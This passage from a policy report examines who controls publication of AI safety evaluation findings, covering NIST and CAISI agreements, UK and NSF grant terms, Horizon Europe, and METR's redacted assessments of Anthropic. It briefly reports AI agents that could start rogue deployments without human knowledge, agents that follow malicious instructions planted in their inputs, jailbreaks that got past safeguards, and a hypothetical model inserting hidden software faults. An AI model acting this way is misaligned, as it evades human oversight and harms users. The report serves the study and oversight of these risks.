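| Department of Energy (2019) | Either party | 30 days, for objections that the publishing party must consider | 30 days, or five years if a party validly marks the result as protected |
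| NIST consortium (2023) | NIST | 30 days, for proprietary information | No limit |

### What changed in May 2026

NIST renamed the group the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium on 29 May 2026 and broadened its aims to include innovation, investment and the adoption of AI. FedScoop described the change as part of a continuing trend away from safety. The new name omits the word "safety", but the consortium still covers much of the subject. Besides the chemical and biological group, one of the six new task groups will develop tools for assessing AI risks, and another will work with IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, on problems such as leaks of sensitive information and susceptibility to attack.

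Existing members did not have to reapply but had to sign an amendment to their CRADAs. The amendment contains a fixed statement that names the member, describes the consortium's purpose and adds that NIST neither evaluates commercial products under the consortium nor endorses them. NIST tells members to make no further public statements about the consortium and warns that it will take "appropriate action" if they do. They may repost announcements only if NIST was the original source. A member planning an outside article, such as an op-ed, should send the draft to NIST for clearance.

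Some control is reasonable, because a company could otherwise advertise its consortium membership as if the government had approved its chatbot. A ban on claims of endorsement would deal with that problem. The request to clear opinion articles goes well beyond it, and NIST does not say in its guidance whether the request covers only articles about the consortium. A professor who writes often about AI evaluation might submit more articles than necessary, or write fewer.

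The combination with Article 4 could be worse than either rule alone. If the amendment leaves the old timing rule in place, the chemistry team could neither publish its result nor tell a reporter that it was waiting for NIST to publish first. Outsiders would have no way to know that a finding was being held back, and NIST would face little pressure to release it.

The amended agreement applies only to the people it names, and NIST requires it to name everyone who contributes, including those who help informally or briefly. A student should therefore at least know she is taking part, and a member cannot avoid the rules by asking someone outside the agreement to do the work.

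PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider*, a summary of the official notice, describes possible consortium research groups on national security, which members could join only at NIST's discretion and under extra rules. NIST will later set the requirements for classified work. Members of those groups may face publication limits that are not in the 2023 template.

### CAISI's tests for the leading developers

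The most sensitive government tests of American AI models take place under separate agreements with their developers. The US AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI in 2025, signed the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in 2024. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024).

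CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The agreements build on earlier partnerships, which CAISI had renegotiated to reflect the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST lists their purposes as sharing information, encouraging voluntary product improvements and helping the government understand AI capabilities and international competition. Evaluators from several agencies may take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings. Under all of these arrangements, findings go to the developer or to officials, but the announcement contains nothing about when the public will see them.

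NIST also did not specify the legal form of the agreements. If they are CRADAs, CAISI could use the statute to withhold its own findings from FOIA requests for up to five years. CAISI does use CRADAs for some of its work, including one signed in March 2026 with OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for analysing data without its owner handing it over. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes research on how to test a system while the model, the data or the test questions stay confidential. If this works, evaluators would hold fewer company secrets and developers would have less reason to object to their reports, but it would still matter who had the right to release the score.

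The May announcement did not list CAISI's more than 40 completed evaluations or give the number published. The public reports appear to cover only a small part of the total. The US and British institutes jointly published two early reports on American partners' models, covering Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. In the Claude report, the US institute stated that publicly known jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, got past the safeguards it tested in most cases.

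So an agreement with a developer did not prevent the government from publishing an unfavourable result. The result was fairly mild for Anthropic, however, because the report identified the same weakness in other companies' models.

CAISI was much harsher in September 2025 about DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. It reported that agents built on DeepSeek's models were far more likely than those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were processing. DeepSeek had released its models for anyone to download, so CAISI could test them without a contract and was free to publish the results. That freedom may explain part of the difference in tone, and so may politics, since the US government has its own reasons to publicise the weaknesses of Chinese models.

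Evaluations may go unpublished for reasons other than hiding a failure. Some covered models that the developers had not released, others may have found nothing of interest, and some reports could help attackers. But outsiders cannot distinguish these cases from one in which CAISI found a serious flaw that the developer did not want disclosed. Publishing even just the model and date of each test once the model was on sale would help.

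The best argument for CAISI's discretion over publication is that developers take part voluntarily. A company that expected every result to be published might stop supplying models with the safeguards removed. The government would then know less, and the developer would lose a chance to fix problems before release. This argument is strongest for unreleased models and for details that would help an attacker. It is weaker once a product is on sale, because customers are then exposed to any problems the developer decided not to fix.

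### The British institute's record

The UK AI Security Institute, which also tests models with their developers' cooperation, has published critical findings but has not always named the models. In May 2024, under its earlier name, the AI Safety Institute, it reported that all five language models it had tested were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks. It did not identify the models or their developers.

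The models were already in public use, but readers of the report could not tell whether the finding applied to a chatbot they used. The joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, published later that year, were more useful to the public in this respect because they named the products.

The institute's freedom to publish findings that a developer opposes is harder to judge. The institute said in 2024 that it would publish a selection of its results and withhold proprietary, sensitive or security-related information. This leaves open who decides whether a result is proprietary, and whether the developer has the final say. If the institute wants early access to a developer's next model, it also has reason to avoid a dispute over publication.

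Because the institute left out the names in May 2024, no single developer had much reason to object. A finding that a named developer had understated a risk would be a much better test of the institute's freedom to publish.

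## Programmes funded jointly by governments and AI companies

The UK AI Security Institute tests companies' models and also runs the Alignment Project, a research fund that some of the same companies help to pay for. In a joint programme like this, a public body advertises the funding and writes the main grant terms, so a company has less power over any single paper. The company may still have separate dealings with the researchers that the public rules do not always cover.

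The US National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds university research, works with companies in two other ways. In 2019 it began the Fairness in AI programme with Amazon to study bias, transparency and accountability in AI systems. Each partner committed up to $10 million over three years, according to ASME's *National Science Foundation and Amazon Team up to Pursue Fairness*. NSF also supports industry-university cooperative research centres, where member companies pay an annual fee and share the results.

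### Who chooses the projects

In its rules for the last call, NSF (2021) said that Amazon would not take part in peer review, observe it or see the proposals. Amazon received only totals, such as the number of proposals in each rating category. Once NSF had picked the winners, it gave Amazon their names, institutions and budgets so that Amazon could pay its share.

AIwire (2019) reported that the rule had done little to reassure sceptics, who thought Amazon, Facebook and Google had too much influence over guidelines for fair AI. A company that helps choose the subject of a call for proposals has some influence over the research before anyone applies. The effect on any one paper is probably small, because NSF's topics included detecting bias and researchers could look for bias in any company's system.

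Companies can be more involved in selecting projects in the Alignment Project. Staff from the institute help shortlisted applicants improve their proposals, which are then assessed by a panel that excludes those staff. But each funder may also review and score applications by its own criteria, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, which does not name the funders that do so. OpenAI, however, wrote in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its $7.5 million would not influence the existing process and would pay for more projects that had already passed expert review.

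Member companies have the most say at the industry-university centres. NSF's *Membership Agreement* gives each of them a seat on an advisory board that recommends which research the centre should do. A board of companies that sell AI agents may be reluctant to recommend studying how those agents fail.

### Who signs the contract

Researchers in the Fairness in AI programme had to deal with Amazon directly, because each project had an NSF grant and a separate Amazon agreement, which could be a contract or a gift. Each funder managed its award at its own discretion. NSF listed the conditions that both funders would impose, but the call did not include the text of Amazon's agreement.

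The grant conditions required researchers to publish all their results promptly, so a clause that let Amazon veto papers would have contradicted them. Amazon might still have been able to stop paying its share, and NSF did not promise to replace the money. NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* explains that NSF's public award records show only the part that NSF paid, so outsiders would have had trouble noticing if Amazon had stopped paying.

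The Alignment Project has several funders, so a researcher's rights depend on which one pays. Researchers funded by the government sign a standard agreement with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), UK AISI's parent department. DSIT warns at the top of the agreement that partners may use different terms. UK AISI's *How to apply* links to the DSIT agreement but not to any partner's, and gives successful applicants one week to review and sign, which is not long for a university contracts office to check an unfamiliar publication clause against its own policy.

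At a webinar in August 2025, an applicant asked whether papers would need approval, since there seemed to be several funders in the background. UK AISI replied that any restrictions would depend on the funding source and the type of project (*The Alignment Project Clarification Questions*, 2025). It advised applicants who expected to publish, as nearly all academics do, to check with its staff. In reply to a similar question, it told them to clarify any requirements with the funder before releasing results. A researcher could therefore win a grant from a public programme without knowing, when she applied, whether a company would have any control over the publication of her paper.

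At the centres, member companies sign an agreement with the universities. NSF writes the agreement and forbids changes to its wording, but is not a party to it.

### What companies may read, delay and use

NSF's conditions gave Amazon no right to review papers. Amazon could ask for progress reports and meetings, but NSF told researchers to keep non-public information out of them. Researchers could choose to withhold data and software that described an invention while they filed a patent, and NSF did not specify for how many days.

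The same rule causes a problem when researchers withhold details for security reasons. Suppose a team finds a phrase that makes a speech recogniser sold by Amazon run a stranger's commands, and plans to leave the phrase out of the paper because publishing it would help attackers. Read literally, NSF's instructions also stop the team from telling Amazon the phrase, so the company would have to find the flaw from the published description. NSF probably did not intend this, and an exception for reporting flaws would have prevented it.

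The DSIT agreement has no clause that lets a company or the government review or delay a paper, and its grants may cover the cost of publishing research. Its definition of confidential information is broad and includes anything the parties develop during the project. But researchers must keep secret only what belongs to the government, and they own the material they produce, so they should be free to publish their findings. They would need DSIT's consent to publish confidential information that the institute gave them, which could include details of a developer's unreleased model.

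The centres give companies the most control. Every member may read any paper containing its centre's results before publication and may ask for a delay. The current agreement leaves blanks for the length of the delay and the deadline for requesting it. The member must justify its request in writing, but NSF does not say which reasons are acceptable.

Older versions were more specific. One that Southern Methodist University hosts online lets a member delay publication for up to a year, for proprietary reasons, if it asks within 60 days. NSF's 2009 *Sample agreement form* has the same 60-day window. If a centre filled in the blanks with these numbers and sent out a paper on 1 March, any member could object until 30 April and hold the paper until the following 1 March. If the paper described a flaw in a widely used AI tool, the other members would have read about it and could protect themselves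 for most of a year while other users stayed exposed.

A year is much longer than the 60 to 120 days that universities usually accept. Dropping the phrase about proprietary reasons may also put the universities' export-control exemption at risk. A centre could restore the limit in its bylaws, but the companies' advisory board has to approve those, so the companies would have to agree to narrow their own right.

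The licences are less of a concern because none is exclusive. Amazon received a free licence to use the inventions and written work from each project and to pass that right on to others. Centre members get free use of the centre's software, and of its patents if they help pay for them. A company with such a licence can use a set of successful attacks to repair its product, but it cannot use the licence to block the paper's publication.

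DSIT takes a similar licence so that it can support other projects. This licence includes the right to publish the material, so the government could in principle release a report that a university was slow to publish. The institute told applicants that the licence goes to the Alignment Project as a whole, which could be taken to include the companies. The DSIT agreement gives it only to the department, although the department may sub-license it.

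| Programme | Who selects projects | Who signs with the university | Company review of papers | Longest delay | Company's licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness in AI | NSF | NSF and Amazon, separately | None in NSF's conditions | No number; researchers may wait to file a patent | Free, non-exclusive, and Amazon may pass it on |
| Alignment Project, DSIT grant | Expert panel and selection board; funders may also score | DSIT | None | None | None, unless DSIT sub-licenses |
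| Alignment Project, other funders | The same | The funder may issue its own agreement | Case by case | Case by case | Depends on the agreement |
| Industry-university centre | The centre, advised by member companies | Member companies | Every paper with centre results | Left blank; one year in an older version | Free, non-exclusive |

### Horizon Europe and the right to object

In Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme, a university and a company working on the same project sign one grant agreement as "beneficiaries" and take on the same duties. One is to make results public as soon as feasible, subject to intellectual property protection, security rules and legitimate interests, as the Polytechnic Institute of Viseu's *Communication, Dissemination, Open Science and Visibility* (2022) sets out. In the Fairness in AI programme, by contrast, the duty to publish applied only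 to the researchers.

Under Horizon Europe, a beneficiary that wants to publish must give the other beneficiaries at least 15 days' notice, with enough information about the results. Another beneficiary may object within 15 days of receiving the notice, but only if it can show that publication would significantly harm its legitimate interests in the results or in its background. The partners can agree on different periods. Under the EU's previous programme, Horizon 2020, the standard periods were 45 days for notice and 30 for objections.

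Suppose a university and a company that sells a medical chatbot share a Horizon Europe grant. The university team finds that the chatbot fails to recommend emergency care in 6% of conversations that describe a stroke. The team wants to submit a paper to a conference by 20 March and notifies the company on 1 March, so the company has until 16 March to object. On 14 March, the company objects that the paper quotes the chatbot's internal instructions, that an appendix lists prompts that switch off its safeguards, and that the 6% figure will drive away customers.

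The complaint about the instructions is reasonable, since they are part of the company's background and a rival could copy them. The team can delete the quotation without weakening the paper. It can also cut the prompts or withhold them until the company has fixed the chatbot. Both changes would take a day or two, leaving time to meet the deadline.

A dispute over the 6% figure is much harder to resolve. The company would argue that the chatbot is its background and that lost sales are a significant harm. The university would reply that a company has no legitimate interest in hiding a danger to patients. The university seems to have the better case, because the company has to prove the harm and has promised to publish results. But the rule does not expressly exclude harm to reputation, and a partner with enough at stake could pursue the objection.

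If the company did press an objection, the 15-day limit would not help the university, because it applies only to raising an objection and there is no similar deadline for settling one. A valid objection delays publication until the partners find a way to protect the company's interest, and in this case the only complete protection would be to remove the finding. The team would have been worse off had it waited until 5 March, the last day that gave the required notice, because the company could then have objected on the day of the conference deadline.

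Even so, blocking publication is harder for the company here than under the UK government's Model Collaboration Agreement 4A, where it can block publication of results it owns without showing any harm. It also has to act before it knows whether reviewers will accept the paper.

The European Commission last updated *HE MGA* (2021), the model grant agreement for Horizon Europe, in June 2026. It changed the ethics rules to allow for research with both civilian and military uses, and its list of changes does not mention the publication rules. The agreement has a separate category for outsiders that contribute in kind. A company that lends computing power without joining the project as a beneficiary therefore gets no notice of papers and no right to object under the publication rules, and would have to rely on its own contract terms.

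### Where the public funder's protection stops

The main gap in all of these programmes comes from model developers' terms of service. A public funder's agreement binds only the people who sign it, so a government grant does not cancel the terms a researcher accepts when opening an account with a developer.

Some Alignment Project grants come with computing credits. UK AISI told applicants in August 2025 that it had a substantial computing budget with Amazon Web Services and other providers, and that it would explain later how it would allocate the Amazon credits. Its guidance for applicants does not include the suppliers' terms of use. In announcing its grant, OpenAI mentioned optional computing resources but did not address publication, or whether researchers who receive help would be exempt from the usual restrictions on safety testing.

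Suppose a researcher with a DSIT grant uses donated credits to show that a model will insert hidden faults into software. DSIT's terms allow her to publish. But the developer could decide that her tests broke its terms of service and suspend her account, as some companies have done to outside researchers. She might still have a paper, but she could not run the extra experiments that reviewers ask for or check whether the next version has the same fault. The suspension could do as much damage as a publication delay, and she would have no contractual right to appeal.

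An unreleased model raises a bigger problem because the developer would normally want an access agreement, which might include a right to review or redact the paper. The DSIT agreement has no clause that would override such terms. NIST's template for its AI consortium sets no limit on how long members may have to wait before publishing, but it does protect them from click-through licences. A joint programme could go further and require companies that donate credits or models to waive any terms that restrict publication of safety findings.

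Researchers can sometimes avoid depending on the partner company for access to tools. NSF promised that nobody in the Fairness in AI programme would have to use Amazon's software or computing infrastructure, so a team could avoid Amazon's terms by working elsewhere. The Alignment Project lets researchers spend grant money on licences for software, data and computing. They could buy access to a model as ordinary customers, without relying on the developer's goodwill, but would still have to accept the developer's terms of service. Neither option helps if the research needs a model that the developer has not released.

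DSIT could also protect researchers' freedom to publish through a rule intended for accounting. Its grant recipients must report outside contributions towards a project's costs before accepting them, and DSIT may refuse permission at its sole discretion. It could ask to see a company's publication terms and refuse permission for contributions that would let the company veto publication, though the grant agreement does not require DSIT to check those terms.

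For-profit applicants have less protection. They may receive venture capital in exchange for equity, and the institute told them to expect additional considerations about commercial or sensitive information. An investor in a start-up that sells safety software has a financial interest in whether the start-up publishes a study showing that the software fails.

### The public funder's own interests

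A government department can also dislike a finding. The DSIT agreement lets the department suspend payments, end the grant or demand all the money back within 30 days if any employee of the institution that holds the grant "brings the Authority into disrepute" during the funding period. The department can also end any grant without giving a reason, on 30 working days' notice (about six weeks).

These clauses protect the department's reputation and do not mention the companies' reputations. They would matter most to a researcher who found that the institute had missed a serious fault in a model it had tested. DSIT would find it hard to defend punishing a university for an accurate paper, and the agreement does not stop the university from publishing after the grant ends. But projects receive their funding monthly in arrears, so even a short suspension could leave a small team unable to pay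 its staff.

Because the institute relies on developers for early access to models, a researcher it funds could also face indirect pressure, even though her contract gives the developers no rights.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The Alignment Project launched with £15 million, and its funding nearly doubled for the first round after OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined. More companies were therefore paying for the research, but the public terms were still the government's.

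In *Our priority research areas*, UK AISI said it expected to take new applications in the summer of 2026. It later said in *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. NSF has also stopped accepting proposals for industry-university centres and expects to issue new rules later in 2026 if it has the money. It could use them to set a maximum publication delay and bring back a list of acceptable reasons for delay. Until then, each centre has to agree the length of the delay with its member companies.

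## Outside evaluators: who decides what is redacted

Research on an unreleased model or a company's internal records usually depends on an access agreement with the developer, whatever a public grant allows. METR's agreements are the best documented, because METR usually tells readers what the company had the right to change. During 2025 and 2026, its terms shifted from approval rights towards redaction rights. A redaction right can still let a company remove most of the evidence, as happened at Anthropic in November 2026.

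### The pilot at four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and those models' raw reasoning, and to non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company chose which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report, which concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust.

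The companies saw a draft of the public report a week before publication as advance notice, but none had the right to approve it. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, under which it had to submit some reports for approval.

However, until a company approved the release of its non-public information, it could withdraw for any reason without the public knowing. Approval came after the private reports, so a company could apparently have read METR's findings and then left. If a fifth company had done that, readers would have seen the same four names. The exit clause that Charnock and colleagues discuss is less damaging, because the public would at least learn that an assessment took place.

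METR had reason to let companies withdraw silently, since it was asking competitors to open their records for a process with no established template, and some might otherwise have refused. That was reasonable for a pilot, but it would be a serious flaw in a regular programme, because the companies with the worst results would have the most reason to leave.

Each company could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself. METR opened the report with a materiality statement, in which an evaluator says publicly whether its conclusions depend on redacted information. METR said the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from redactions noted in the text. But it noted a redaction only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admitted was a subjective call. Companies removed several interesting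 details that supported METR's main claims, and the report does not mark where.

METR also admitted that its need for good working relationships had affected its work. That need was part of the reason for the silent exit and made METR slower to contest redactions. METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on safety or capabilities, although a customer choosing between them might want such comparisons. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

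Careful editing can remove claims from any report, but METR may have applied stricter standards to claims that would annoy a company than to claims that would please one. METR stands by its conclusions, and it deserves credit for describing pressures that most evaluators keep to themselves. Refusing company money does not remove these pressures, because METR also uses free model access from the companies in its own research and engineering, and it could lose that access too if the relationship were damaged.

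### Redactions before the pilot

METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 is a useful comparison because a METR staff member, Lucas Sato, later listed the redactions on the forum LessWrong. He wrote that they covered details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI on 1 August. He said none of them affected METR's conclusions. A list like this helps readers more than a materiality statement alone, because someone studying how GPT-5 reasons might consider the missing extracts important and would know to ask for them.

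METR has often reviewed Anthropic's own risk reports. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both the full and redacted drafts, so METR could see what the public would miss. In March 2026, METR (2026) published a similar review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, with a section on the redactions in the public version. This arrangement lets an outside evaluator who has read the full text say whether the company's redactions are reasonable.

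That check works only if there is something to redact. In a May 2026 review of another Anthropic risk report, METR said that Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any specific redactions. Yet the report relied substantially on internal tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey, which the public saw only in summary. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave out the underlying evidence. A company that publishes only summaries of its data has nothing to redact, and its report can look more open than one with visible redactions.

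### September's promises and October's negotiations

Companies decide whether to give evaluators access, so an evaluator that insists on better publication terms risks getting none. In September 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the UK AI Security Institute.

Later that month, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days that they should have "editorial independence". Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both said they would welcome evaluators inside their companies. A letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton soon set out conditions for such arrangements, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors,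 watchdogs want full access* (2026).

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (13 October 2026) reported, however, that in private negotiations both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. It cited two unnamed people familiar with the talks. Both companies feared that "embedded" evaluators, who work inside a company, would take its secrets to rivals.

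A redaction right does not address that fear, because it covers only what an evaluator publishes. The companies and evaluators therefore discussed other measures, such as having company staff watch embedded teams at work and banning an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If that ban applied to whole organisations, METR could not embed staff at several companies at once to compare how they manage the same risk. A ban that applied only to individuals would cause fewer problems, though few people have the skills for this work.

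Another person who knew of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that the information the companies most want to protect can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge risk. For example, the amount of computing power behind a new model would interest both rivals and anyone trying to estimate how soon a more dangerous model will arrive.

Stan (2026), summarising the Reuters report for The Next Web in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, writes that both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, and that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on. Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not fit all its work. It said that evaluators it already knew chose their own methods and findings and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and sign off reports by new firms while they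 learned how its models work.

A right to sign off a report is an approval right. Anthropic's reason is understandable, since a newcomer may misread an unfamiliar system. But a right to comment on drafts would catch most mistakes without letting the company stop the report. New firms are also the least able to refuse a sign-off term. In September Anthropic had named Faculty, which belongs to the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. If the rule covers Faculty, Anthropic could hold back Faculty's report.

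OpenAI told Reuters that it did not want to approve whole reports. It said that it usually removes confidential details and that evaluators can disclose when it has made large cuts. That leaves open who decides what counts as large. Stan also mentions a contract, seen by Reuters, which states that the companies already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without consent. Such a term would go far beyond anything METR has described, and Stan does not name the companies.

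Neither company's reply contradicts the central claim that it sought more control than its public promises implied. But the reported shift within days suggests the September promises had some effect, perhaps because evaluators could quote them to the companies.

### Two sets of terms in one month

METR published its approach to transparency on 14 October, and Anthropic announced its new arrangement the next day. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results. Anthropic said it could not make everything public because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would instead see this information and give the public evidence and reasoned conclusions. Anthropic also said that evaluators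 should not hold equity in the company they assess.

The older terms still applied to a review that appeared five days later. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could veto the review and redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing. The METR researchers made small changes after Anthropic's comments, mostly to wording and clarity, but changed no conclusions.

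The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They added that examples missing from the public version had led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An unused veto can still make reviewers cautious, but it did not prevent this criticism.

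The 5 November terms were better for METR on paper, since Anthropic could redact but no longer veto, yet far more of the evidence was withheld from the public. The October review drew only on Anthropic's internal risk report, while the November team had months of deeper access and much more to publish.

| METR publication in 2026 | What the company could do | What METR told readers |
|---|---|---|
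| Frontier Risk Report, covering February to March | Redact its non-public information, or leave silently before approving its release | Noted only the redactions it considered highly relevant |
| Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment, 20 October | Veto the review or redact any part | No redactions and no changed conclusions |
| Assessment of AI research at Anthropic, 5 November | Redact any non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |
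| Review of Anthropic's section on automated research, 5 November | Redact any non-public information | Described every redaction important to its conclusions |

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The November assessment examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If AI systems help build their successors, dangerous abilities could arrive sooner than governments or AI companies expect.

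Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's access to Anthropic. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff between 12 August and 29 October. Its staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power for training, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free model use, mostly for analysing data.

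METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

On a simple reading, if the rate of progress rose from 1 to 2, AI supplied about 0.8 of the increase, and Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 without it.

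METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with the publication terms. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR was able to share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them.

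Unlike the narrower university contracts, the phrase "any non-public information" does not separate what the company supplied from what the researchers discovered. Read literally, it could cover an unpublished number that METR had calculated itself. Anthropic allowed the conclusions to be published, but the summary of terms does not specify whether it had to.

### What readers could still check

Readers could examine the benchmark evidence most closely. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one. It found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It also published the results of other reasonable analyses, which ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

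When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. A sceptical reader can therefore make a respectable case that the acceleration is well below a doubling using only what METR published, even though much is missing from the report.

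The claim about what caused the speedup is much harder to check. A benchmark trend can show that progress has sped up, but it cannot separate AI's contribution from that of extra staff, more computing power or a good idea. Doing so takes the kind of internal records that Anthropic describes as commercially sensitive, so outsiders have little evidence to test the 80% figure. That figure matters a great deal for policy because an acceleration driven by AI may lead to further acceleration.

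METR partly made up for the redactions with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It described every redaction important to its conclusions, either in the table or in the text. Readers therefore know roughly what kinds of evidence are missing, though METR warned that it could not describe some redactions clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

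Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were uncertain how to put it together. If the evidence had clearly supported one conclusion, a reader who trusted METR's honesty would have lost little by not seeing it. But honest experts can disagree about ambiguous evidence, and the public has only one small team's interpretation. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

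In the widely read commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted the main conclusions, including that METR had seen no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further, but regretted that Anthropic had redacted material on that point. His readers could not tell how hard METR had looked for a bottleneck or how close it had come to finding one.

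### Why Anthropic removed it

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This can be a safety argument as well as a commercial one. Amodei had called in September for companies to slow frontier development. If Anthropic has found ways to make AI research much faster, publishing them would help other developers speed up, including those with weaker safeguards.

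The same information is also worth a lot of money to Anthropic. Both motives lead to the same redactions, so an outsider cannot tell which one explains a particular redaction. The agreement did not require Anthropic to show that a given passage would help a rival. METR could at least judge whether the missing evidence mattered, but it had no stated power to overrule a redaction it thought unjustified.

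Some evidence suggests that Anthropic did not use its redaction rights to hide embarrassing information. On the same day, METR published a review of the company's August risk report under the same terms, comparing the public version with a private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the difference. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company put its central estimate just under two, considered that figure more likely too high than too low, and acknowledged that the total could plausibly exceed two.

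In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

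Anthropic could have redacted the private wording as non-public information but did not. This counts in the company's favour, because the disclosure made its August statement look less than candid. The disclosure also shows why outside access is worth having even on imperfect terms, since nobody could have found the discrepancy from the public report.

### The case for open evidence

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who works with METR, had argued for a higher standard six weeks earlier in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She writes that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and that companies' claims about safety are too vague to confirm or refute. She thinks evaluators should therefore spend less effort verifying those claims and more producing concrete evidence, which they should publish as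 fully as possible. Outsiders would still have to trust that an evaluator was not lying, but they could form their own views on the hard scientific questions.

She expects three benefits. Companies would learn how competitors handle problems such as monitoring. They now learn this mostly from public documents, because sharing details privately is legally and socially awkward. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from speed than company staff do, could help set standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

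Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to negotiate redactions and will not have time to publish everything. When METR investigated a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI platform Hugging Face, it explained its methods but did not share its prompts or code. She still thought a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as she could, but no reader of the November assessment can interpret its findings that well.

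Anthropic's reason for the redactions conflicts most directly with Cotra's hope that competitors will learn from one another about safety. Companies can share a method for monitoring AI agents without speeding up anyone's research, but the details that would persuade a sceptic that AI speeds up research may also show a rival how to do it. The November assessment is therefore probably the hardest case for her view, and it would be a mistake to treat its level of redaction as normal for evaluations of safeguards.

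Her point about judging the evaluators is stronger. METR has published years of work that outsiders can inspect, so many readers will take its word. A less capable firm, or one friendlier to the company it evaluates, could issue a report with the same proportion of evidence missing and the same materiality statement, and readers would have almost no way to tell the difference.

### Parliament asks for the full report

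On 27 November Liam Byrne MP, chair of the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Pip White, who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland. According to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026), he asked for the complete METR report by 4 December, or an explanation of each redaction.

On the day of the deadline, Anthropic refused to provide the full report or the omitted information. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and that the committee was right to examine them. She gave the same explanation for all the redactions, that the information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other developers. She accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to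 verify METR's work", and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

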